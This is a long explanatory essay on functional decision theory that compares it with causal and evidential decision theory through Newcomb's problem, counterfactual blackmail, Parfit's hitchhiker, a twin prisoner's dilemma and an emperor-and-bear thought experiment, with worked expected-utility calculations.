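# Functional decision theory and the order of decision and prediction

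## Predictors and the standard theories of choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. Some of its hardest cases involve a predictor, someone or something that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast. For example, suppose a blackmailer holds a secret that would ruin her victim, but publishing it would expose her as well. She would rather not publish, so she studies people first and sends a threatening letter only to those who would pay. A man who receives the letter decides how to answer after it arrives, but she sent it because of how he would answer, and in that sense the letter follows from his decision.

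The usual view is that a blackmailed man should pay, because a modest payment is better than ruin. Wolfgang Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes it as standard lore that an agent can sometimes be better off irrational. His first example is blackmail, where a blackmailer would leave alone a man she knew would refuse, but a rational man who has received the threat pays. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an attempt to overturn that verdict. An FDT agent asks which output of her own reasoning would have the best results. She treats the predictor's forecast as depending on that output, and refuses to pay even after she has received the threat. FDT remains a minority view among academic decision theorists. A hostile critic, the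 blogger Bentham's Bulldog, puts the number who hold it at zero in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*.

### Expected utility and the word "if"

FDT and its rivals share a starting point. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much she wants it. She then rates each act by its expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the outcomes it might have, weighted by how probable each outcome is if she does the act. For an act *a* and possible outcomes *o*:

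EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

She should choose the act with the highest total.

The weights have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* shows why with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. Not studying *dominates* studying because it is better in every state of the world he has considered. His mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for a similar case. Passing is worth 1 to a student who studied and 5 to one who did not, while failing is worth −8 and −2 respectively. The chance of passing is 0.9 with study and 0.2 without. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2)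 = −0.6.

Nobody disputes the student's case, but the two standard theories differ on what "if" means in "the probability of *o* if *a*".

Evidential decision theory (EDT) directs the agent to choose the act that would be the best news to learn she had done. Its "if" is an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the outcome given the information that she acts this way. Writing *A* for her act and E for an expected value:

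EDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(U | *A* = *a*)

Causal decision theory (CDT) directs her to choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Its "if" concerns what would happen were she to bring the act about:

CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(U | do(*A* = *a*))

The "do" is easiest to explain with a causal graph, a diagram that has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) gives each node an equation that determines its value from the nodes that point to it and a term for everything the diagram leaves out. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a chosen value. Only the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows are then recomputed, and all others keep their values.

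A standard example shows how this differs from learning a fact. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people want to smoke and also tends to give them cancer. Arrows run from the lesion to both smoking and cancer, but not from smoking to cancer. Learning that a woman smokes makes it more likely that she has the lesion, and so that she will get cancer. An intervention that makes her smoke removes the equation that tied her smoking to the lesion, so her chance of cancer does not change.

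Schwarz's textbook also gives figures for this case. Smoking is worth 1, cancer is worth −10, and the probability of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. EDT's formula gives −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so she should abstain. CDT's formula recommends smoking, because it adds 1 whether or not she will get cancer. Most readers find the causal answer more natural here, since abstaining would spare her some bad news but would not prevent the disease. Evidentialists can reply with the tickle defence. If the lesion works by giving her an urge to smoke, she can already feel the urge, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares think the example is badly confused and would like philosophers to drop it, but it is still the quickest way to see what an intervention leaves out.

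### Newcomb's problem

Many people favor the other theory when a predictor replaces the lesion. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or box B alone ("one-boxing"). A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in box B only if it forecast that she would one-box. The predictor has since left, and nothing can now change what the boxes hold.

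| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) lists conditions that most tellings of the problem leave unstated. Two of them matter for every case of this kind. First, the agent has ample time to think after the predictor has finished, so her deliberation then cannot causally influence the forecast. Second, only this one episode counts, so she has no reason to build a reputation for future predictors. Dollars also stand in for utility, so there is no need to settle how much a second million is worth.

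An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence about box B. The box is full with probability 0.99 given that she one-boxes and 0.01 given that she two-boxes.

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point print $999,000 for the EDT agent's one-boxing. That is a slip: from the same probabilities they later get $990,000 for an FDT agent, who also takes one box.)

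A CDT agent bases her choice on the causal graph. Her predisposition, the way she is inclined to think about such choices, causes both her act and the forecast. The forecast determines what is in box B, and the contents of box B and her act together determine her payout. Intervening on her act can change only the payout, so the probability *p* that box B is full is the same whichever act she considers.

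One-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is, so she two-boxes. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she will almost always find box B empty.

The conflict arises even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If it is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility once that accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Because such modest accuracy is enough, Neal can describe experiments that someone could actually run, with a predictor that relies on statistical patterns in people's backgrounds. He argues that participants in those experiments should take both boxes.

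One-boxers argue that nearly everyone who took one box left with a million dollars, nearly everyone who took two left with a thousand, and money was the only aim. Two-boxers answer with a thought experiment, which Schwarz's textbook lays out. A friend has seen inside box B and will signal which choice would pay you more. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. You know her advice before she gives it, so you may as well follow it. On this view, the rich one-boxers owe their money to luck in the options they faced, not to choosing well. Someone facing a full box B chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while someone facing an empty one chooses between nothing and $1,000.

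That reply depends heavily on treating the contents of the box as part of the agent's circumstances, over which she has no control. One-boxers will be reluctant to accept this, because a forecast of what she would do determined the contents. I doubt the example alone can settle who is right, and philosophers have argued about it for fifty-seven years without reaching agreement. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, about 31% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards one-boxing.

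### Predictors that choose the situation

Newcomb's predictor does not reveal its prediction to the agent. It fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and the agent sees the same two boxes either way. Whatever the prediction was, she still makes the choice it was about, and anyone can then check whether it was right.

The blackmailer, by contrast, forecasts how a man would respond to a threat. If she expects him to refuse, she doesn't send one. She is a *counterfactual predictor*, meaning that she acts on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise, and her action determines whether it does. The driver in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit is another. She finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she expects him to pay her once he is safely there. A man who would not pay therefore never reaches the city, where he would have made that choice.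 Making box B transparent turns Newcomb's predictor into a counterfactual predictor too, because the forecast then determines what the agent sees before she chooses.

Such a predictor responds to the agent's *policy*, a rule that gives an action for each observation the agent might make. "Pay if a threat comes" is a policy, and a person can have it all his life without receiving a threat. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the agent observes nothing that bears on the forecast before she chooses, so her policy amounts to a single act. With a counterfactual predictor, a policy of refusing may mean that no threat comes, so the agent never actually refuses.

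CDT and EDT disagree over Newcomb's problem because one considers causes and the other evidence, but they also agree again when the predictor is counterfactual. Once the man has read the letter, a CDT agent in his place reasons that refusing cannot unsend it. An EDT agent has already taken the letter into account as evidence, and given that the threat is real, "I paid" is better news than "I refused". Both pay, so a blackmailer who knows how they reason can safely write to them.

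Real predictors make mistakes, and a single accuracy figure such as Newcomb's 99% doesn't show which mistakes they make. Neal notes that a predictor could be better at forecasting one-boxers than two-boxers, though he mostly assumes equal accuracy for simplicity. For a predictor that makes threats, the *hit rate*, *h*, is the chance that it threatens an agent who would give in, and the *false-alarm rate*, *e*, is the chance that it threatens an agent who would not. A blackmailer who is right 99% of the time about both kinds of agent has *h* = 0.99 and *e* = 0.01. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider one who always threatens an agent who would pay and has a 0.0009 probability of mistakenly threatening one who would refuse, so *h* = 1 and *e* = 0.0009.

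Overall accuracy can be very misleading. Suppose that 99 people in 100 would pay, and that a lazy blackmailer writes to everybody. She is right about 99% of her targets, which sounds like Newcomb's predictor. But *h* and *e* are both 1 because everyone gets a letter, regardless of how they would respond. An agent's gain from being someone who refuses depends on *h* − *e*, which is how much less often threats reach refusers than payers. The false-alarm rate *e* also matters for another reason. If it were exactly zero, no refuser would ever get a letter. Because it is slightly above zero, a few do, and a theory of choice has to cover their decision.

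## Two ways of ordering a decision and a prediction

Whether the blackmailer's letter comes before or after her victim's decision depends on which of three easily confused meanings "before" has.

*Chronological order* is the order in which events happen in time.

In *causal order*, one event comes before another if a chain of causes leads from the first to the second. Causes precede their effects, so causal order never contradicts order in time, but it leaves many pairs of events unordered. For example, a kettle boiling in Lima and a door closing in Oslo an hour later have an order in time but no causal order, because neither affects the other.

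*Logical order* is the order in which facts depend on one another. One fact comes before a second if the second would have been different had the first been different. The main reason for having this order is that it can include facts without a date. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, because both displays depend on the same sum. They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. Two systems that compute the same function both depend on it, whether or not either system causes the other.

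Functional decision theory treats causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down what her calculator shows, her note comes after the display in time and depends on it both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. Suppose her calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If she had bought a green one instead, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

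An agent's reasoning computes her *decision function*, which maps her beliefs, goals and observations to an action. A predictor who forecasts her choice by working through the same reasoning computes the same function, like a second calculator given the same sum. The reference entry *Newcomb's Problem* describes this as a causal model with one extra item, the logical fact of whether her algorithm outputs "one-box" or "two-box". That fact affects both the prediction and her choice. A lesion that causes cancer does not depend on the output, because it computes nothing about her choice.

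The three orders rank some of the cases so far as follows.

| | In time | Causally | Logically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying and passing the exam | Studying first | Studying first | Studying first |
| The two calculators' displays | Either first | Unranked | Unranked, but both come after the sum |
| Newcomb's forecast and the agent's choice | Forecast first | Unranked, but both come after her predisposition | Unranked, but both come after her decision function's output |
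| The blackmail letter and the man's answer | Letter first | Letter first | The letter comes after how he *would* answer, and his actual answer comes after both |

As the table shows, the common claim that the prediction comes after the decision in logical order is right only if "the decision" means the output of the decision function. The prediction does not come after the agent's hand moves. Nothing travels back in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that an FDT agent who understands physics would agree.

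### Three candidates for the decision point

To compare her options, an agent has to treat some facts as settled and let others vary with her choice. The *decision point* is the place, in time or in a structure of dependence, where she compares the options while holding everything prior to it fixed. Moving the decision point can change which act comes out best, even if her beliefs and desires stay the same.

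Causal decision theory (CDT) places the decision at the moment when the agent physically acts. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction comes before that moment, so the agent treats the contents of box B as fixed, although she doesn't know what they are.

Another possibility is the moment when the evidence is in. The agent holds fixed whatever she has learned and compares her acts on that basis. We usually learn things before we act on them, but holding fixed what she has learned differs from holding fixed what is in place before she acts. The contents of an opaque box B are in place before she acts but are not part of her evidence, so EDT lets them vary with her choice. Evidence can also concern what happens after the act. Suppose a crystal ball that is never wrong has shown a traveller that she will arrive with a broken leg, and she must still choose between a mountain road and a safer one.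 Her evidence now includes an injury that her choice may cause. Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* studies choices made with this kind of knowledge. It quotes the philosopher David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, who found them "much more problematic" than Newcomb problems, and it cites others who have amended CDT specifically to deal with them. So even people who reject FDT disagree about how evidence should limit what a choice can change.

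In the structure of dependence, FDT places the decision point at the output of the decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares explain how this differs from CDT using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between a type and its tokens. When comparing options, a CDT agent varies a token, her individual physical act. An FDT agent varies the type, and with it the behaviour of everything that computes the same function, including the predictor's model of her. She holds fixed whatever does not depend on the function's output, such as a lesion or the weather.

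That placement creates a difficulty that CDT doesn't have. *Operationalizing FDT*, a post that tries to turn the theory into a procedure, explains it using Parfit's hitchhiker, with a rescue worth 1,000 and a payment that costs 1. An intervention on a node can be defined as setting the node's value while keeping everything the agent has observed, or as first making her forget the values of all downstream nodes and then setting it. In a causal graph the two definitions are equivalent, because everything downstream of her act is in the future and she hasn't observed it yet. In a logical graph, "I am in town" is downstream of "Does my algorithm pay?", and a hitchhiker who has reached town has already observed that she is there. If she keeps that observation, paying is worth 999 and not paying is worth 1,000, so she doesn't pay. If she forgets it, paying is still worth 999 but not paying is worth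 0, because the driver would have left her in the desert.

So logical order alone does not produce FDT's verdict. The agent must also set aside what she has seen if it depends on the output she is choosing.

Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that someone who can commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. By committing he means turning one's later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. The commitment happens before the prediction and helps to cause it, so the advice is the same under every way of ordering the events. The theories differ on what an agent should do if she never committed herself and still has a choice to make.

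### The emperor's bear

*Narrative Breadcrumbs vs Grizzly Bear*, a blog post, describes a case that makes the disagreement unusually clear. An emperor enjoys watching his pet bear chase people down and kill them. He has brought a captive to the forest below his tower. She can't outrun the bear, but she thinks she has a 25% chance of tiring it out by dodging around the trees. She also knows that the emperor would rather not feed the bear people who put up a poor chase, because they spoil its training. So she shouts that if he releases the bear, she will stand still and bare her throat. The emperor can read people's intentions from their faces with 99% accuracy. He studies her through a spyglass and answers that she won't, adding that he would have let her go if it had been true. He then opens the cage, and the bear is now running at her.

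We assume that a captive who stands still in front of the bear always dies and that every captive the emperor frees survives. We take "99% accurate" to mean that he predicts correctly for 99% of the captives who would stand still and 99% of those who would run.

We can first evaluate each policy from the point before the emperor decides. Of the captives who would stand still, he frees 99% and mistakenly releases the bear on the other 1%, who die.

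Standing still: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 99%

He releases the bear on 99% of those who would run, and a quarter of them escape. He mistakenly frees the other 1%.

Running: 0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01 × 1 = 25.75%

If we count from after the release, the captive can no longer be one of those he freed, so she has no chance if she stands still and a 25% chance if she runs.

| Chance of survival | Stand still | Run |
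|---|---|---|
| Before the emperor decides | 99% | 25.75% |
| With the bear already loose | 0% | 25% |

Both rows are correct. The captive has the same wish to live and the same beliefs about the emperor and the bear in each, and only the decision point differs. She should run according to CDT and EDT, which use the bottom row, but stand still according to FDT, which uses the top row.

Of 10,000 captives who would stand still, 9,900 go free and 100 die. Of 10,000 who would run, 100 go free and 2,475 outlast the bear, so 2,575 survive. If the 100 who died standing still had run instead, about 25 of them would have lived. But a captive who would run once she saw the bear coming is a runner, and the emperor predicts her choice on that basis. She could have the better chance of release and still run from the bear only if he could not foresee her change of mind.

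The result doesn't depend on 99%. Here the hit rate *h* is the chance that a captive who would run faces the bear, and the false-alarm rate *e* the chance that one who would stand still does. A captive who would stand survives with probability 1 − *e*. One who would run survives if he frees her, or if he doesn't and she escapes:

(1 − *h*) + 0.25*h* = 1 − 0.75*h*

Standing still is therefore the better policy when 1 − *e* is greater than 1 − 0.75*h*, that is, when

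*e* < 0.75*h*

With *h* at 0.99, standing still is the better policy as long as *e* is below 0.7425, so the emperor could misread almost three in four of the people who would stand. If he is equally accurate about both kinds of captive, standing still is better when he is right more than about 57.1% of the time. If he cannot tell them apart at all, *e* equals *h* and running is better.

### What "99% accurate" leaves open

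These sums assume a meaning of "99% accurate" that is not in the story. The figure could instead mean that 99% of the captives on whom the emperor releases the bear would have run. That is different from a rate among runners, and the relation between the two rates depends on how many captives would run and how many would not.

For example, suppose that 9,900 of the emperor's 10,000 captives would stand still and 100 would run, and that he is right about 99% of each group. He releases the bear on 99 of the runners and, by mistake, on 99 of the others. Half of the people who face the bear are then ones he misjudged, although he reads faces as well as before.

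The opposite mismatch matters more for the captive's choice. Suppose she knows only that 99% of those he releases the bear on would run. If only 1% of captives would stand still, he could reach that figure by releasing the bear on everybody, as the lazy blackmailer did, and her best policy would be to run. If 2% would stand still and he releases the bear on everyone who would run, the same figure means that he also releases it on about half of those who would stand. Standing is then the better policy, at roughly 50% against 25%. The better policy switches from running to standing when about 1.3% of captives would stand still.

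In an online discussion of the case, one participant took the emperor's accuracy to apply only to captives whose reasoning seems, from the inside, like this captive's. When the emperor opens the cage on such people, 99% of them run, and when he leaves it shut, 99% of them would have stood still. The participant thought it strange for anyone to believe this about herself, but it is close to what the captive needs to know. An emperor who reads faces may predict most people correctly because they are obviously terrified, yet do no better than chance with someone who has thought hard about whether to stand.

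### Where the problem starts

In a short exchange about the decision point in the same discussion, one side argued that the problem begins after the release. The story says the bear is already loose, so nothing the captive does can keep it in its cage. On this view, a captive who stands still so that the release won't have happened is overlooking the fact that it already has. The same argument applies to someone who has already received a blackmail letter.

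The reply was that this "confuses chronological priority with logical priority". The emperor opened the cage before the captive ran or stood still, but he opened it because of what she would do. According to the person who replied, the bear is loose because she will run, rather than the other way round, and if she were going to stand still, the emperor would have seen it and left the cage shut.

The reply needs a small qualification. In one sense she does run because the bear is loose, since she wouldn't be running otherwise. But the fact that she *would* run if he released it comes before the release in logical order. That fact is her decision function's output for a particular observation, and it can be settled even if she never makes that observation.

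The reply also leaves out the emperor's errors, as its author acknowledged. With a perfect predictor, no captive ever stands still in front of a loose bear. With this one, 1% of those who would stand still have to do it, and for them it is false that the emperor would have left the cage shut. He didn't. A captive cannot rule out that she is one of them, though his verdict gives her reason to doubt it. If she was 90% sure beforehand that she would stand, the release should bring that down to about 8%:

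(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

An FDT agent treats this as a forecast, so she can still choose to stand. If she does, she learns that the emperor was wrong about her.

Even if the wording is repaired, it is doubtful that the reply should persuade someone who does not already accept FDT. A causal decision theorist can agree that the emperor's judgment tracked her decision function and comes after that function's output in logical order. He can still say that she is choosing what to do with her legs, and that the cage door does not depend on them. He distinguishes the two orders and thinks the causal one is relevant to choice.

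Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point against their opponents. They argue that taking both boxes dominates only if one changes the act while keeping the prediction fixed, which is CDT's way of comparing options. They conclude that dominance cannot be a neutral test between theories, because every theory has its own version of it. By the same reasoning, logical priority cannot be a neutral test either. Each side can therefore accuse the other of winning by definition. For example, Bentham's Bulldog insists in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that decision theories judge decisions, not the dispositions it would be good to have, and a commenter accuses him of defining his way to victory.

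They do offer one argument that does not assume FDT. They say that imagining a different act from the same decision function is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. This argument has some force when the predictor is perfect. It has much less in the emperor's case, because a captive can stand still in front of a loose bear, and about one in a hundred of those who would stand end up doing so.

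The deadlock is older than FDT. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is God. He argues that God's past belief can depend on a later choice without backward causation, because the choice makes the belief true, and making something true is not causing it. This would give an outsider a reason to take the dependence seriously, but only when the predictor literally knows the future. Craig accepts that without such foreknowledge, the agent's choice and the contents of the boxes are independent. His argument therefore doesn't cover the emperor, who only reads faces.

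Craig also describes a dispute over what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Lewis held the past fixed, so on his view someone who took both boxes would have had $1,000 less if she had taken only one. The philosopher Terence Horgan held the predictor's accuracy fixed and let the past differ slightly. If she had taken one box, he argued, the predictor would have foreseen it and filled box B. To decide between the two views, Horgan argued that because the agent is virtually certain the predictor has judged her correctly, possibilities in which he is wrong are irrelevant to her decision.

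That is a better kind of argument because it starts from something the causal decision theorist also believes. It works best while box B is closed and she can think of the prediction as matching whichever choice she makes. It works less well for the captive. When she considers standing still, she has to imagine either that the bear is in its cage, though she can see it isn't, or that the emperor misjudged her.

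Another participant in the online discussion, who agreed that some facts must count as logically past, offered a more practical reason. If an agent treats whatever she has observed as settled, other people can work out which observations will make her give in and arrange for her to make them. If so, people who reason like a causal decision theorist will meet more bears, which should worry him too. He can answer that this is a good reason to become someone who stands still, if there is time before the emperor looks. But the captive is asking what to do after he has looked, and the argument would have to show why the 9,900 people he set free should count in her decision in order to persuade her.

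## How functional decision theory places the decision

The way an FDT agent in the captive's place compares her options leads her to count the 9,900 people whom the emperor set free. She works out what would follow if her decision function, given the sight of a loose bear, output "stand still", and what would follow if it output "run". The emperor's judgment depends on that output, so the bear probably stays in its cage in the first case and probably comes out in the second. For this comparison, she needs to know which things depend on her decision function and have a rule for using what she has already seen.

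### Dependence, causes and correlations

The two calculators in Yudkowsky and Soares both show 7336 because both compute the same sum. They would still agree if humans had built one and aliens on the other side of the universe, who discovered arithmetic for themselves, had built the other. The agreement therefore doesn't depend on an ordinary common cause, such as the design history that calculators on Earth largely share. Subjunctive dependence requires only that both calculators compute the same function, and Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what sort of thing a mathematical function is.

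A predictor who forecasts a choice well needs some representation of the agent, such as a mental picture, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If the agent is deterministic and the representation is perfect, the agent and the representation always give the same answer. An imperfect representation sometimes gives a different answer, like a calculator occasionally upset by a cosmic ray, so the dependence between them is weaker but still there. Soares and Levinstein write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017) that "subjunctive dependence is not time-sensitive", so it holds even if the predictor finished her work before the agent was born.

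In a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, this dependence exists without causation. Two women who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither can affect the other's choice, so CDT agents both defect and get $1,000 each. An FDT agent treats both choices as outputs of one function. She gets $1,000,000 if it outputs "cooperate" and $1,000 if it outputs "defect", so she cooperates. The twins may choose at the same moment, so the dependence doesn't require either choice to come first.

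The smoking lesion problem distinguishes dependence from mere correlation. In a test that Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, someone offers a CDT agent two binding commitments. One makes her take a single box in Newcomb's problem and takes effect before the forecast. The other stops her from smoking and takes effect before any cancer spreads. She would accept the first, because it makes a full box much more likely, and reject the second, because it would not affect her chance of survival. An FDT agent takes one box and smokes. She treats the forecast as depending on her output because the predictor models her reasoning, but she holds the lesion fixed because it does not.

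### The formula

In all three theories, the agent imagines taking each available action, works out how good the result would be and picks the best. Yudkowsky and Soares give FDT's way of doing this in the fourth equation of their paper:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) := argmax over *a* in 𝒜 of E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = *a*))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *P* | The agent's beliefs, as a probability distribution |
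| *G* | A graph with an arrow from each thing to whatever directly depends on it, whether the dependence is causal, logical or mathematical |
| *x* | What she has observed |
| 𝒜 and *a* | The set of actions open to her, and one action from that set |
| V | The utility of the outcome |
| E(V \| …) | The average of V, using her beliefs as modified by whatever stands to the right of the bar |
| do(…) | An intervention, which sets one variable and recomputes only what lies downstream of it in *G* |
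| FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) | A variable in her own model that stands for the output of her decision function on these inputs |
| argmax | The action that makes the average largest |
| := | "is defined as" |
| FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) | The action she ends up choosing |

To apply the formula, the agent sets the variable for her own output to one of her possible actions. She then recomputes everything downstream of that variable in *G*, including other people's forecasts of what she will do, and averages the utility of the results. She repeats this for each of the other actions and takes the action with the highest average.

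"FDT" appears on both sides of the equation, and the underlining distinguishes the action itself, on the left, from a name for that action inside her model, on the right. The equation isn't circular because she can use the name before she knows which action it stands for, just as anyone can write "the sum of 6288 and 1048" without having added the numbers. In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved a theorem that shows how to build a program that contains an accurate description of itself in this way.

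A more serious difficulty is that a function has only one output on a given input, as a matter of mathematical necessity. If the agent is going to take one box, then "my decision function outputs 'two-box' on this input" is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 being 3159, but she still has to suppose it to compare the two options. This makes her supposition a *counterpossible*, a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that makes any chosen mathematical sentence true and works out the consequences, but they don't know how to define one. The formula instead takes the graph *G* as given, and they call finding the right graph perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

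To avoid the impossible supposition that the agent's decision function has a different output, they considered having her ask what would happen if she used a different function. That supposition is possible, but Newcomb's predictor has studied the function she really uses. For the forecast to vary with her choice, she would have to imagine the predictor forecasting as though her real function behaved like the substitute, which requires the impossible supposition again.

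Soares and Levinstein stress that an agent following FDT still chooses which action to perform, not which algorithm to have. They sum up the method as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." If nothing correlates with the agent's act except its effects, as when the student decides whether to study, the three theories' formulas agree on the value of each option. The formulas can differ when someone predicts the agent or reasons as she does.

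### How an observation enters

CDT's formula in the same notation has a place for what the agent has seen:

E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*)

In CDT's formula, *x* is to the right of the bar as a known fact, so a CDT agent has observed *x* in every situation she imagines. In FDT's formula, *x* appears only in the name of the variable that the agent sets. A captive who sees the bear loose sets her function's output for "bear loose". If she saw the cage still shut, she would set its output for "cage shut" instead. Her observation determines which input she is choosing an output for, but she may observe something else in the situations she imagines. What she observes can therefore differ between the situations she imagines for different options.

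The FDT agent does not have to doubt what she sees. If someone offered her a bet on whether the bear was loose, she would bet that it was. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish her beliefs from the hypothetical situations she builds out of them, which they compare to notes on scratch paper. She uses these hypotheticals to rank her options and then discards them.

It might seem that an agent who reasons like this would ignore ordinary evidence, such as a wet pavement when she is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She doesn't, and the reason is easy to see if we split the value of an action into two parts:

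value of *a* = P(*x*) × (average utility where she sees *x*) + P(not *x*) × (average utility where she does not)

Her output for *x* normally affects the outcome only if she sees *x*. In that case, the second part is the same for every action, and so is P(*x*). Leaving them out can't change the ranking of actions, so she picks the same action she would pick if she treated *x* as a known fact.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) gives an example. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an agent states the probability that the next ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards her for accurate probabilities. Her function's output for "the first ball was red" affects her score only in sequences of draws that begin with a red ball, where four of the remaining nine balls are red. Her best output is therefore 4/9, the same answer that updating would give,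 even though she never explicitly updates her beliefs.

The simplification fails for a counterfactual predictor because P(*x*) depends on *a*. In the captive's case, *x* is the sight of the loose bear, and P(*x*) is 0.01 if her output is "stand still" and 0.99 if it is "run". So even though she is looking at the bear, the formula gives the chances of survival she had before the emperor decided, which are 99% for standing still and 25.75% for running.

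### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares work through the formula in most detail on Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she forecasts that the agent would take box B alone on seeing both boxes full. As before, 99% of her forecasts are right. The agent sees $1,000 in box A and $1,000,000 in box B.

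A CDT or EDT agent now treats the contents of the boxes as a known fact. Taking both gets her $1,001,000 and taking one gets her $1,000,000, so she takes both.

An FDT agent's graph has two variables for her output, one for seeing box B full and one for seeing it empty. The forecast depends on the first variable and on whether the predictor makes a mistake. The forecast determines what is in box B, and the contents determine which output determines her action. Since she sees a full box, she sets the output for "full". Let *q* be the probability that she would take both boxes on seeing box B empty.

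| Output for "full" | Forecast | Box B | What she does | Average payout | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Right (0.99) | Full | Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| One-box | Wrong (0.01) | Empty | Follows her output for "empty" | $1,000*q* | $10*q* |
| Two-box | Right (0.99) | Empty | Follows her output for "empty" | $1,000*q* | $990*q* |
| Two-box | Wrong (0.01) | Full | Takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

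One-boxing: $990,000 + $10*q*

Two-boxing: $10,010 + $990*q*

One-boxing is better by $979,990 − $980*q*, which is at least $979,010 whatever *q* is. So she takes only box B and leaves the $1,000 she can see. In the situation she imagines for two-boxing, box B is usually empty and the output she is now choosing never reaches her hands.

The correct value of *q* is 1. The predictor predicts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so the forecast doesn't depend on her output for "empty", and she loses nothing by taking the $1,000 when that is all there is. With *q* at 1, the totals are $990,010 for one-boxing on seeing a full box and $11,000 for two-boxing. Of 10,000 agents who would one-box on seeing a full box, 9,900 get the million and 100 find box B empty and get $1,000. Of 10,000 who would two-box, 100 get $1,001,000 because the predictor errs, and 9,900 get $1,000. One-boxing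 is the better output as long as the predictor is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

Anyone who checks this against the paper will find a discrepancy. Just before the calculation, Yudkowsky and Soares print the quantity to maximise with "OBS = *full*" to the right of the bar. If the agent really conditioned on that, she would keep only the two rows of the table in which box B is full, and two-boxing would win by $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. Their sums include the rows in which it is empty, as their general formula requires, so the extra term must be a slip. (They also misprint $10,010 as "$110,00".)

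The wording of the predictor's rule matters too. Suppose the predictor filled box B whenever she expected the agent to one-box. An agent could then resolve to take both boxes if box B was full and only one if it was empty, which would make every forecast wrong. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, avoid this as Drescher does, by having the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to one particular observation.

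FDT combines two features, though a decision theory could have either without the other. An FDT agent lets whatever logically depends on her decision function vary with her choice, and she does not condition on what she has seen.

| | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two-box | Defect |
| CDT without conditioning on observations | One-box | Defect |
| FDT with conditioning on observations | Two-box | Cooperate |
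| FDT | One-box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, FDT's answer depends on the agent not conditioning on what she sees. MacDermott and colleagues point out that choosing a whole rule makes no difference if she still does. A causal theorist can reach FDT's answer if he evaluates decision rules by their physical effects, because the agent's rule was in place before the forecast and helped to cause it. In effect, he moves the decision to before the forecast. That doesn't help with the twin, because neither woman's rule causes the other's, so he would need logical dependence as well.

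### Timeless and updateless decision theory

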